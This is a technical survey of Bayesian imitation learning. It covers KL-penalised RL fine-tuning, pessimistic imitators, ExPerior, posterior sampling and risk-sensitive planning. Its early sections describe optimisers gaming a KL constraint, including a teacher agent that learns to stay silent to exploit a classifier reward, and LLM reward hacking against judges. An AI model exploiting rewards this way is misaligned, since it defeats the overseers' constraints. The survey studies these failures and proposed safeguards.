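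Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed asking the demonstrator only when the total weights behind two predictions differ by no more than ε, the most weight that malign hypotheses could have. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for demonstrators who never act at random, as long as ε is not too large compared with the weight of the true hypothesis.

### Why a KL penalty may not restrain an optimiser

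Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward r. To keep the new policy close to the original imitation policy (the base policy), they subtract a penalty of λ KL(new policy‖base policy). The best policy under this penalty gives each output x a probability proportional to base(x) exp(r(x)/λ), which is the maximum-entropy formula with the base policy as the reference distribution.

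Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, because of the same property that lets a learner recognise a habit. A policy of always going left around the fountain for 100 days has a KL divergence from the single averaged policy of ln 2 per day, or 69 nats in total (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Its KL divergence from the Bayesian mixture of the two habits is only 11 nats. If the two habits were perfectly consistent, it would be 0.7 nats, regardless of the number of days.

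A strong optimiser can exploit this discount. Suppose the imitator has never seen a closed road and gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, after a closure, the driver always uses the pavement. For a policy that does this, KL(policy‖imitator) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in total, however many closures it meets. If the real driver would never do it, KL(policy‖driver) is infinite. Good imitation does not rule this out, because training only makes KL(driver‖imitator) small, and here it is 0.001.

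The formal argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable policy and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−program length). Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, that policies with nearly the maximum reward are therefore dangerous, and that the agent can find them.

For any event that has never happened, each program in the imitator's prior has a counterpart that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the reward. The extra code takes Δ bits, mostly to describe the reward, the event and a target level of reward. Both programs fit the record equally well, so the modified one has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Switching to the reward-seeking policy after the event therefore incurs a penalty of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the agent's whole lifetime.

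More demonstrations help very little. They raise Δ by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem does not establish how large Δ is for a real system, and a total KL limit well below Δ could still prevent the switch.

Other penalties may be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes, only ever raises the probability of reward-maximising actions, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A KL limit at least rules out anything that is impossible under the base policy.

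### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. The reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats.

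With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
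|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

If a policy always does something and stays within a budget of 10 nats, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests, but they did not measure that distance.

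With the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

The experiment shows that an optimiser can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL penalty. It tests only part of the theory, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. The theorem also concerns a policy that is simple because it maximises the reward, which is not why silence is simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

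### A pessimistic base policy

Their remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. Its probability for each action is the minimum over the leading hypotheses. If the true demonstrator is among them, this minimum is never above the demonstrator's own probability, and so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

Any policy within the KL limit is therefore at least that close to the real demonstrator. In the closed-road example, one leading hypothesis is that the driver never uses the pavement. The minimum probability of driving on the pavement is then 0, so any policy that might do it has an infinite KL divergence.

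Sometimes no policy satisfies the limit, and the agent has to stop or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues also expect the limit to make it harder for the agent to perform far better than the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. A small collection of networks could represent the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out an important hypothesis.

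*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that is computable. It draws a candidate output from one of k models at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output) / (average of all k probabilities).

With the two fountain habits as the models and s = 1, it accepts a candidate 20 per cent of the time, which is also how often the imitator acts without asking. But it can try up to R candidates before abstaining, so increasing R makes it answer more often but also raises the risk.

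### Later evidence on KL penalties

By 2025, not all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy, although Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe them all that way in the conference version of their paper. *DAPO* (2025), published four months before that version, drops the penalty when training models to reason at length, because these models move far from the base model anyway. Its reward is whether the final answer is correct, which is harder to exploit than a learned score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the dominant algorithm for such training still includes the penalty, although some recent work omits it.

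The penalty also seems weak when the reward comes from another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge. Penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, according to a stronger judge. This fits Cohen and colleagues' conclusion but does not show that their mechanism was the cause.

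In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify a different cause, which applies even if the base policy is completely trustworthy. Suppose errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, so that the base policy produces an output with a spurious reward above R with probability 1/R². For R = 1,000,000, an agent that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average reward by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.02 nats. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, for which a KL penalty works better, but they warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed.

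Other researchers have changed the reward or the measure of distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar outputs, and finds that policies trained on it do better without a KL penalty than with one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises differences in which states and actions the agent visits, rather than in its action probabilities, and reports better results under the true reward in all the environments tested.

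The problem arises only when an imitator is combined with an optimiser. A Bayesian imitator that is sampled directly would only rarely act on its unlikely hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary, including one by Christiano.

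Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to agents that maximise reward, but without a KL penalty. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. In an unfamiliar situation it cannot rule out a huge loss, so its expected reward falls, and once this reaches −1 a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that it is never the first to cause an event E if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant.

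This protection may require the agent to hand over often for safety. The bound on how often it does so grows in proportion to L, which has to be about a billion if K(E) + C is 30 bits. The agent also avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is not computable in its ideal form, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation.

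## How can demonstrations from better-informed experts become a prior for a learner?

Experts often know things that records of their actions leave out. A doctor's choice of drug may reflect a conversation with the patient, and a driver may avoid a bridge after hearing about an accident on the radio. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh et al., 2024) studies a learner that has such records but not the experts' information. The paper gives self-driving cars, healthcare and finance as possible applications.

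In this setting, every task has a hidden context, such as the patient's condition, which comes from an unknown population of contexts. Each expert sees the context of one task and acts Boltzmann-rationally for that task. The learner has the experts' states and actions but not their contexts. It then faces one new task whose context comes from the same population. It cannot see this context either, but it receives rewards and can try the task repeatedly.

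Experts-as-Priors (ExPerior), a method by Balazadeh and colleagues, uses the demonstrations to estimate how common each context is. This estimate becomes the learner's prior for the new task. The approach is a form of empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior.

### One shared context or many

The simplest example is a bandit, a task with a single state in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. Suppose there are two arms and two contexts. Arm 1 is better in context 1, arm 2 is better in context 2, and experts choose the better arm 90% of the time. In ten demonstrations, the experts chose arm 1 seven times and arm 2 three times.

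If all ten experts faced the same context, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods, which means adding their logarithms:

ln P(c | demonstrations) = constant + ln P(c) + Σ ln mᵢ(c),

where mᵢ(c) is the probability of demonstration i in context c. Each choice of arm 1 multiplies the odds in favour of context 1 by 9, and each choice of arm 2 divides them by 9. With equal priors, the odds are 9⁷/9³ = 6,561 to 1. The three experts who chose arm 2 must all have made mistakes.

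If each expert instead faced a separate context, we can use the record to estimate the share of tasks with each context. When a share s of the tasks have context 1, experts choose arm 1 with probability 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). This equals the observed 0.7 when s = 0.75. The odds that a new task has context 1 are then 3 to 1.

With 700 choices of arm 1 and 300 of arm 2, the first calculation gives odds of 9⁴⁰⁰ to 1, while the second still gives 3 to 1. More demonstrations make us surer of the share, but we still can't learn from them which context the next task will have.

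### Deriving the maximum-entropy expert prior

Many distributions over contexts may explain the demonstrations about equally well. ExPerior selects the one closest to a reference distribution μ₀, which describes what the learner would assume without any demonstrations. Under a candidate prior μ, the probability of demonstration i is

uᵢ = Σ μ(c) mᵢ(c), summed over the contexts c.

The problem is to minimise KL(μ‖μ₀) while keeping the average of ln uᵢ over the N demonstrations at or above a threshold ℓ. When μ₀ is uniform over a finite set of contexts, this is the same as maximising the entropy of μ.

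A multiplier λ puts a price on the threshold, and a second multiplier, κ, keeps the total probability at 1:

Σ μ(c) ln(μ(c)/μ₀(c)) − λ((1/N) Σ ln uᵢ − ℓ) + κ(Σ μ(c) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each μ(c) to zero gives

ln(μ(c)/μ₀(c)) + 1 − (λ/N) Σ mᵢ(c)/uᵢ + κ = 0,

and therefore

ln μ(c) = constant + ln μ₀(c) + Σ αᵢ mᵢ(c), with αᵢ = λ/(N uᵢ).

This is the maximum-entropy expert prior. Apart from the reference term, its log is a constant plus a weighted sum of the likelihoods, whereas Bayes' rule for a shared context sums their logarithms. The difference matters most when a demonstration is impossible in some context. Bayes' rule eliminates the context because of that one demonstration, while in the expert prior the demonstration adds nothing to the context's score and other demonstrations can still support it.

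The weights αᵢ depend on uᵢ, which depends on the prior we are trying to find. We can get around this by passing to the dual problem. Treat each uᵢ as a separate variable, with αᵢ as the price of keeping it equal to Σ μ(c) mᵢ(c). Minimising over μ and the uᵢ then leaves a problem in the weights alone:

maximise (λ/N) Σ ln αᵢ − ln Σ μ₀(c) exp(Σ αᵢ mᵢ(c)).

This objective has one unknown per demonstration, regardless of the number of contexts. It is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the maximum, λ/(N αᵢ) = uᵢ, as required.

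In the two-arm example, λ = 10 gives a weight of 1.48 to each choice of arm 1 and 3.07 to each choice of arm 2. The rarer choice has a larger weight because the current prior explains it less well. The log odds for context 1 are (0.9 − 0.1) × (7 × 1.48 − 3 × 3.07) = 0.93, so its share is 0.72.

The user decides how closely the prior must fit the record. The first column below gives the largest permitted KL divergence of the observed proportions (70 and 30 per cent) from the proportions the prior predicts.

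| Permitted divergence | λ | Share of context 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.082 or more | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.031 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.0015 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 0 | Grows without limit | 0.75 |

A tight constraint makes the prior match the observed split exactly, while a looser one moves the prior towards the reference distribution's even split. Some slack is sensible with only ten demonstrations, because another ten experts might easily have split six to four. A full Bayesian treatment would also put a distribution on the share. If that distribution starts out uniform, its mean after these ten choices is 0.70.

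### Different contexts or careless experts?

The estimate of 0.75 depends on experts being right 90 per cent of the time. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, the same record gives a share of 0.83. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, the share is 1, and all the variety in the record comes from mistakes.

One choice per expert cannot settle which of these is true, but two can help. An expert chooses the same arm twice 82 per cent of the time in a population with a share of 0.75 and 90 per cent reliability, compared with 58 per cent of the time with one shared context and 70 per cent reliability. Long demonstrations are therefore more informative than the same number of actions from separate experts, as long as we know which actions came from the same expert. For the same reason, we can use a distribution over policies to recognise a habit.

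The learner's tasks also have to come from the same population as the experts' tasks. If the experts were specialists who saw mostly unusual patients, a prior fitted to their decisions will overestimate how common those patients are elsewhere.

### Posterior sampling

Any Bayesian method can use the resulting prior. Balazadeh and colleagues use posterior sampling, an idea from 1933 that *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) applied to MDPs. In each episode, the learner takes these steps:

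1. Draw one context at random from the current distribution.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that context and follow it to the end of the episode.
3. Update the distribution on the rewards received.

The learner tries each context's policy in proportion to the probability that the context is the true one. It explores widely while it is unsure and stops exploring once the evidence is clear, so it needs no separate exploration bonus.

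Suppose the better arm wins 80 per cent of the time and the other arm 20 per cent. Whichever arm the learner pulls, the outcome favours the true context with probability 0.8 and changes the odds by a factor of 4. We can then calculate how often, on average, the learner will pull the worse arm over an unlimited number of pulls.

| Prior probability of context 1 | Wrong pulls if the task has context 1 | Wrong pulls if it has context 2 | Average when 75% of tasks have context 1 |
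|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no demonstrations) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.75 (separate contexts) | 0.95 | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| 0.99985 (shared context) | 0.002 | 11.96 | 2.99 |

The population prior reduces the average number of mistakes by 19 per cent. Treating the same demonstrations as evidence about one shared context increases mistakes by 69 per cent, so here the learner would do better without the demonstrations. Under that assumption, it starts with almost all its probability on context 1, and when the task has context 2 it makes about a dozen wrong pulls before it recovers.

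The opposite mistake is to use the population prior when all ten experts faced the learner's own task. This wastes most of what the experts knew, and the learner makes 0.95 wrong pulls in context 1 when it could have made almost none.

A prior can also be overconfident because it was estimated from too few earlier tasks. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) addresses this problem for a learner that estimates its prior from a series of tasks instead of from experts. One version of its algorithm widens the estimated prior, which serves a similar purpose to loosening ExPerior's constraint. The paper proves bounds on how much worse the learner performs with a learned prior than with the true one. In a simulated recommendation task, the learner performed nearly as well as one that knew the true prior.

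### The posterior for a Markov decision process

In an MDP, a demonstration is a whole trajectory. Its likelihood mᵢ(c) is the same product of Boltzmann-rational action probabilities as in Bayesian IRL, computed from Q_c, the optimal Q-values in context c. To derive the learner's posterior, Balazadeh and colleagues also assume that the context affects the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and that each reward is Gaussian around its mean.

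Under the first assumption, the transitions cancel out of the calculation. They multiply mᵢ(c) by the same number in every context, and the weight αᵢ is inversely proportional to uᵢ, which contains that number too. The transitions in the learner's own experience cancel for the same reason, and the learner's actions cancel because it chose them without knowing the context.

Only the rewards remain. As in ValueWalk, the Bellman equation turns Q-values into average rewards:

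r_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_c(s′, b).

The log density of a Gaussian reward r with variance σ² is a constant minus (r − r_c(s, a))²/(2σ²). Adding this for each step of the learner's experience to the log prior gives the maximum-entropy expert posterior:

ln P(c | experience) = constant + ln μ₀(c) + Σ αᵢ mᵢ(c) − (1/(2σ²)) Σ (r − Q_c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_c(s′, b))².

The experts' demonstrations enter through the weighted sum of the mᵢ(c), and the learner's own rewards through the squared errors. The weights αᵢ stay fixed as the learner gathers experience, so the rewards eventually outweigh the demonstrations unless two contexts predict the same rewards.

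The paper's version of this result has the maximum and the average in the wrong order. It averages over next states before choosing the best action, as if the learner had to choose its next action before seeing which state it had reached. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a room with two doors. A prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either door, and a sign in the room shows which. The room is worth 10, because the learner can read the sign. Averaging first gives only 5, because each door is right only half the time.

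The true context would then predict a reward of 10 − 5 = 5 for an action that gives 0. With σ = 1, each visit lowers the true context's log probability by 12.5 on average relative to a context that predicts the reward correctly, which divides its odds by about 270,000. The order makes no difference when each action has a single outcome. An algorithm that uses the recorded next state also avoids the problem, because it takes the maximum separately for each state it reaches.

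### From exact posteriors to ensembles

Posterior sampling requires a draw from this distribution before every episode. This is easy with a few contexts, but a deep network for Q-values may have millions of parameters, and the posterior over them has no closed form. Sampling by MCMC would require evaluating a long series of candidate networks after each episode, and the samples might still come from only one of the posterior's several peaks.

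For deep networks, Balazadeh and colleagues therefore use an ensemble, a set of L networks that each represent one guess about the Q-values. The learner picks a network at random, follows it for an episode and trains the networks on what happened. The probability of a demonstration becomes an average over the ensemble:

uᵢ ≈ (1/L) Σ mᵢ(Q_ℓ).

Because this is an average, one network can fit demonstrations to which another assigns very low probability. The ensemble can therefore represent several contexts, whereas a single network would have to fit a compromise between them.

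An ensemble is a crude approximation. Ten networks cannot assign roughly the right probability to a context that occurs in one task in a thousand. The networks may also become too similar during training, which makes the learner stop exploring while it is still uncertain.

### How well does ExPerior work?

Balazadeh and colleagues report that ExPerior did better than copying the experts, learning online from scratch, and methods that combine online and offline data. They report this result for bandits, MDPs and partially observable MDPs, in which the learner sees only part of the state.

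The bandit experiments also included a parametric prior, which assumes a particular family of distributions and fits its parameters to the demonstrations. As expected, it performed best when the assumed family was correct, since it has less to learn, but it lost that advantage when the family was wrong. In the two-arm example, separate bell-shaped priors for each arm would be wrong in this way. They miss that one arm is good exactly when the other is bad, so a loss on arm 1 would not change the learner's estimate of arm 2.

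Balazadeh and colleagues also prove a regret bound for bandits, but it includes an extra factor of K, the number of arms, so it is loose when K is large. The standard bound for posterior sampling, which is proportional to the square root of the entropy of the optimal arm, gives a sense of how much a prior can help. In the two-arm example, the demonstrations reduce that entropy from 0.69 to 0.56, which lowers the bound by 10 per cent. The actual number of wrong pulls fell by 19 per cent.

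The MDP test was Deep Sea, where only a long run of correct moves reaches the reward. Suppose the reward is in one of ten columns and each unsuccessful trip rules out one column. With a uniform prior, posterior sampling takes 5.5 trips on average to find the reward. If the experts always ended up in the same three columns, a prior limited to those columns reduces the average to two trips. A learner that copied the experts would also visit those three columns, but it would keep returning to the empty ones.

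On Frozen Lake, the partially observable test, ExPerior failed when β was 0.1. At that β, an expert choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 picks the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time. Even ten choices favouring one context would give odds of just 2.7 to 1, so the demonstrations provide little information for the prior.

Frozen Lake also illustrates a more general difficulty, which is that experts have no reason to demonstrate behavior that only a less-informed learner needs. An expert who can see thin ice walks straight past it, but a learner who cannot see it may do better by taking a long detour. Posterior sampling does not solve this, because each policy it follows is optimal for some possible context, with the location of the ice already known.

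### When expert and learner face the same task

Three papers from 2023 assume that the demonstrations come from the learner's own task, as when a new operator takes over a machine from an experienced one. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct in this case, and the main question is how much to trust the expert.

*Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies bandits and describes the expert's competence with two numbers. Deliberateness, β, is the rationality coefficient, and knowledgeability, λ, measures how accurately the expert knows the arms' average rewards. The expert has an estimate of θ, the vector of true average rewards, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1/λ, and chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(β × that arm's estimated reward).

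Their demonstrations include rewards, so the informed prior combines two kinds of evidence:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(expert's choices | θ) × P(rewards | choices, θ).

The middle factor can make a large difference. Suppose the average rewards of two arms have independent standard normal priors, and individual rewards vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The expert chose arm 1 ten times, for an average reward of 0.5. A learner that uses only the rewards has learned nothing about arm 2, so its first choice under posterior sampling is arm 2 a third of the time. If the learner also knows that the expert knows both averages exactly and that β = 5, the probability that arm 2 is better falls below 1 in 10,000.

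The two parameters affect repeated choices differently. A careless expert's mistakes vary from choice to choice and average out, while a misinformed expert keeps making the same mistake. If λ = 1 in the example above, no number of choices by the expert can alone reduce the variance of an arm's average reward by more than half. Asking a second expert helps more than watching the first one again, and the method can include several experts with different levels of competence.

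Hao and colleagues tested this on bandits with 5 independent arms, and with 20 arms whose rewards depended on 5 shared parameters. They used ten demonstrations and 1,000 rounds of learning, and averaged the regret over 100 runs. Using the demonstrations' rewards alone reduced regret only slightly, and the expert's quality made almost no difference. Modelling the expert's choices reduced regret substantially, and the reduction grew with β and λ.

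The method also kept a clear advantage despite some errors in the model of the expert. This was true when the expert chose the apparently best arm with a fixed probability and otherwise picked at random, and when the true β was 10 and the learner assumed a value anywhere from 1 to 20. The learner can estimate β from the demonstrations, though this increased the regret. Estimating λ is much harder, because a single expert provides only one example of how far an expert's beliefs can be from the truth.

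The regret bound depends mainly on how many different arms appear in the demonstrations. If good experts use only 3 of 100 arms, and those 3 almost certainly include the best one, the bound falls by a factor of about 12. Posterior sampling concentrates on those three arms automatically, so the learner does not have to restrict itself to them.

### The same idea in larger tasks

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. The expert's outcomes are now informative as well as the actions, because they show how the environment works. For a model θ of the environment, the posterior after the demonstrations is

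P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) Π P_θ(s′ | s, a) π_θ(a | s),

where π_θ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the optimal Q-values under θ. The learner starts posterior sampling from this distribution.

The regret bound depends on ε, the probability that the first sampled policy is not optimal. Regret over T episodes grows at most as √(εT), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the task. If the expert is competent enough, ε shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The proof also assumes that every state has a clear best action and that every state an optimal policy can reach has probability at least p.

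The constants are pessimistic. With 100 states, ten steps per episode and p = 0.1, guaranteeing an ε below 1 per cent takes about 22,000 demonstrations, far more than the experiments used.

Exact sampling is impractical here too. Hao and colleagues instead find the single most probable set of Q-values for a randomly altered copy of the data, and repeat this with new alterations before each episode. The quantity to minimise is

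(1/(2σ²)) Σ (r + z + max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))² − Σ w (β Q(s, a) − ln Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))),

plus terms for the prior. The first sum covers both the demonstrations and the learner's own experience, and the second covers only the expert's actions. The numbers z are Gaussian noise added to the rewards, and each w is a random weight with an average of 1. Where the data leave little doubt, the alterations hardly change the answer. Elsewhere the answers vary widely, and this variation makes the learner explore.

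Without the random terms, the first sum is a standard objective for learning Q-values from experience, and the second is a standard objective for imitation. Bayes' rule therefore determines how to weight the two, whereas designers of combined methods usually have to choose the weights by hand.

The experiment tested the algorithm on a ten-step Deep Sea, with either one or five recorded expert moves for each pair of state and action. Each move to the right carried a small penalty and failed 10 per cent of the time, and reaching the far corner gave a reward of 1. Over 300 episodes, both learners that used the demonstrations did much better than one that ignored them. Modelling how the expert chose made little difference when β was small but a large difference when β was large.

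When the true β was 5, the results hardly changed as long as the assumed value had the same order of magnitude. Assuming a value far too low hurt performance, especially with the smaller dataset, because the learner treated the expert's actions as nearly random and ignored them.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, adapt the method to tasks that never reset. The learner must choose when to draw a new hypothesis, so it keeps the first for one step, the second for two, and so on. They prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithms. If the demonstrations reveal the optimal policy with certainty, regret stays below a constant however long the learner continues. With small sets of demonstrations, the method outperformed methods that learned only online on tasks that are hard to explore.

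Offline preference data, like demonstrations, can inform a prior. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), the learner builds a prior from a rater's recorded comparisons between trajectories, then uses a form of posterior sampling to decide which new trajectories the rater should compare.

### Seeing only the expert's results

In ExPerior, the learner sees the experts' actions but not their outcomes. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer et al., 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the learner sees only the expert's outcomes. The expert and learner face the same bandit, and the expert always chooses the best arm. The learner therefore gives more weight to worlds in which the best arm is more likely to produce the observed outcomes.

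Suppose either arm 1 is best and wins 90 per cent of the time, or arm 2 is best and wins 60 per cent of the time. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the expert wins nine of ten rounds, the probability that arm 1 is best rises to 91 per cent. But if the best arm wins 90 per cent of the time in both cases, the learner can't tell from the expert's results which arm to choose, however many rounds the expert plays.

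Their regret bound expresses this difference exactly. Over T rounds, the expected regret is at most

C √(T (H(A\*) − I(A\*; D))),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem, H(A\*) is the entropy of the optimal arm under the prior, and I(A\*; D) is its mutual information with the expert's outcomes D. Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy from seeing the data. It is zero in the second version of the example, so the bound does not improve.

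Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider a learner that can process either its own result or the expert's each round, but not both. They propose choosing whichever has more mutual information with the optimal arm. This rule greatly reduced regret in worlds where the expert's outcomes almost identify the environment. They extend it to experts who may be incompetent or compromised, in which case the learner must also infer whether to trust the expert.

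### Learning to explore from experts who never explore

All of these methods need an explicit model of the expert and of the possible tasks. In 2023, Lee and colleagues introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network that is instead trained to behave as if it had a posterior. During training, it receives a history of interaction with a task and a state from the same task, and learns to predict what an expert who knows the task would do in that state.

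*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) summarises why this works: after enough training, choosing an action from the network's predictions is equivalent to forming a posterior over tasks from the history, drawing one task from it, and taking that task's optimal action. The network never represents the posterior explicitly, and its prior is the mix of tasks in the training data.

The theory requires training data that cover every history the learner might meet, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, avoid this with ASTEROID, a method that trains only on histories the learner produces. In each round of training, the learner, a neural network, attempts some tasks without seeing their hidden contexts. An expert who knows the contexts then performs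 the same tasks, and the learner trains to predict the expert's actions from its own earlier attempts.

The main example has three doors, one of which is correct. An expert who knows the answer always goes straight to it, so a student that copies the expert without using its own history chooses at random every time and needs three attempts on average. With ASTEROID, the training data include histories in which the student has already tried door A and failed. The expert never goes to door A in those tasks, so the student learns to try B or C next. It then needs two attempts on average, although no expert demonstrated a search.

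Tarbouriech and colleagues' chain shows why the choice of training states also matters. An expert who knows whether the last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 goes down the chain only when the reward is 1. ASTEROID trains on states from the expert's own runs, so the student learns to keep going once it has started. If the training states were random points in the chain, the experts would choose to leave half the time, and the student would rarely reach the end.

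Poddar and colleagues prove that if the student's average prediction error on its own histories is ε, its behaviour over K episodes differs from posterior sampling by at most an amount proportional to εK. If the student instead trains on a fixed set of histories, the gap can grow as εK², because early errors lead to histories unlike those in the training data.

They tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, including navigation in simulated homes and robotic manipulation. With the same amount of exploration, it achieved about twice the returns of the alternatives, and it needed up to 100 times less interaction than reinforcement learning. It also explored more efficiently than the frontier models they tested. On a real robot working without vision, it raised the success rate by 40 per cent over standard imitation of an informed expert.

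ASTEROID, however, needs training tasks that the student can attempt and an expert who can perform the same tasks with full information. This is realistic in a simulator, but a hospital with only old case notes cannot let a student treat the same patients first. With such records, the learner still has to infer the hidden contexts from what the experts did, as ExPerior does.

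## How should an agent act when it is uncertain what the expert wants or would do?

A posterior over rewards does not determine the best action, because the agent also has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to reward A and 0.1 to reward B. A bold action is worth 10 under A and −50 under B, while a cautious action is worth 3 under either.

| Decision rule | Bold action | Cautious action | Choice |
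|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | 10 | 3 | Bold |
| Posterior mean | 4 | 3 | Bold |
| Average over the worst tenth | −50 | 3 | Cautious |
| Worst case | −50 | 3 | Cautious |

The last two rules differ when the bad hypothesis is very unlikely. If the probability of B falls to 0.01, nine-tenths of the worst tenth comes from A. The bold action then averages 4 over that tenth, so the agent takes it. The worst-case rule still rejects the bold action because its worst case is still −50.

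### Planning for the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward also minimises the expected loss, which is the average shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. The proof relies on the fact that the value of a fixed policy π is linear in the reward:

V^π(s, R) = w(s, π)·R, and so E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π)·E[R],

where w(s, π) lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward. The best achievable value under each reward does not depend on the agent's choice, so the same policy has the smallest expected loss. In the example, the bold action has an expected loss of 0.1 × 53 = 5.3, and the cautious one 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

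This result lets the agent solve one planning problem instead of comparing policies under thousands of sampled rewards. But it assumes that the transition probabilities are known, that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while acting, and that the user cares only about the average. The candidate rewards also need a common scale. If we double every value under B, the cautious action is still the best one under B, but it now also has the higher posterior mean, 3.3 against −1.

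Ramachandran and Amir claim that the result holds however we combine the losses from different starting states. It holds for the sum of the losses, but not in general for other measures, such as the largest loss. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the agent has a separate choice in each of two states.

| Policy | Losses under reward 1 | Losses under reward 2 | Expected sum | Expected largest loss |
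|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the mean reward | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alternative | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

The alternative has a slightly higher expected sum, but its losses occur together, so the expected largest loss is much smaller.

### Bayesian robust optimisation

The average over the worst tenth is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a return X and a level α, which is 0.9 for the worst tenth, the definition is

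CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)).

An older measure, value at risk, is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least α. For the bold action at α = 0.9 it is 10, unaffected by the possible loss of 50. Value at risk is also computationally hard to optimise.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine caution with average performance. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

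λ E[return] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[return],

where both terms refer to the posterior over rewards. With λ = 1 this is planning for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 only the tail matters. In the example, the agent takes the bold action only if λ is above 0.98.

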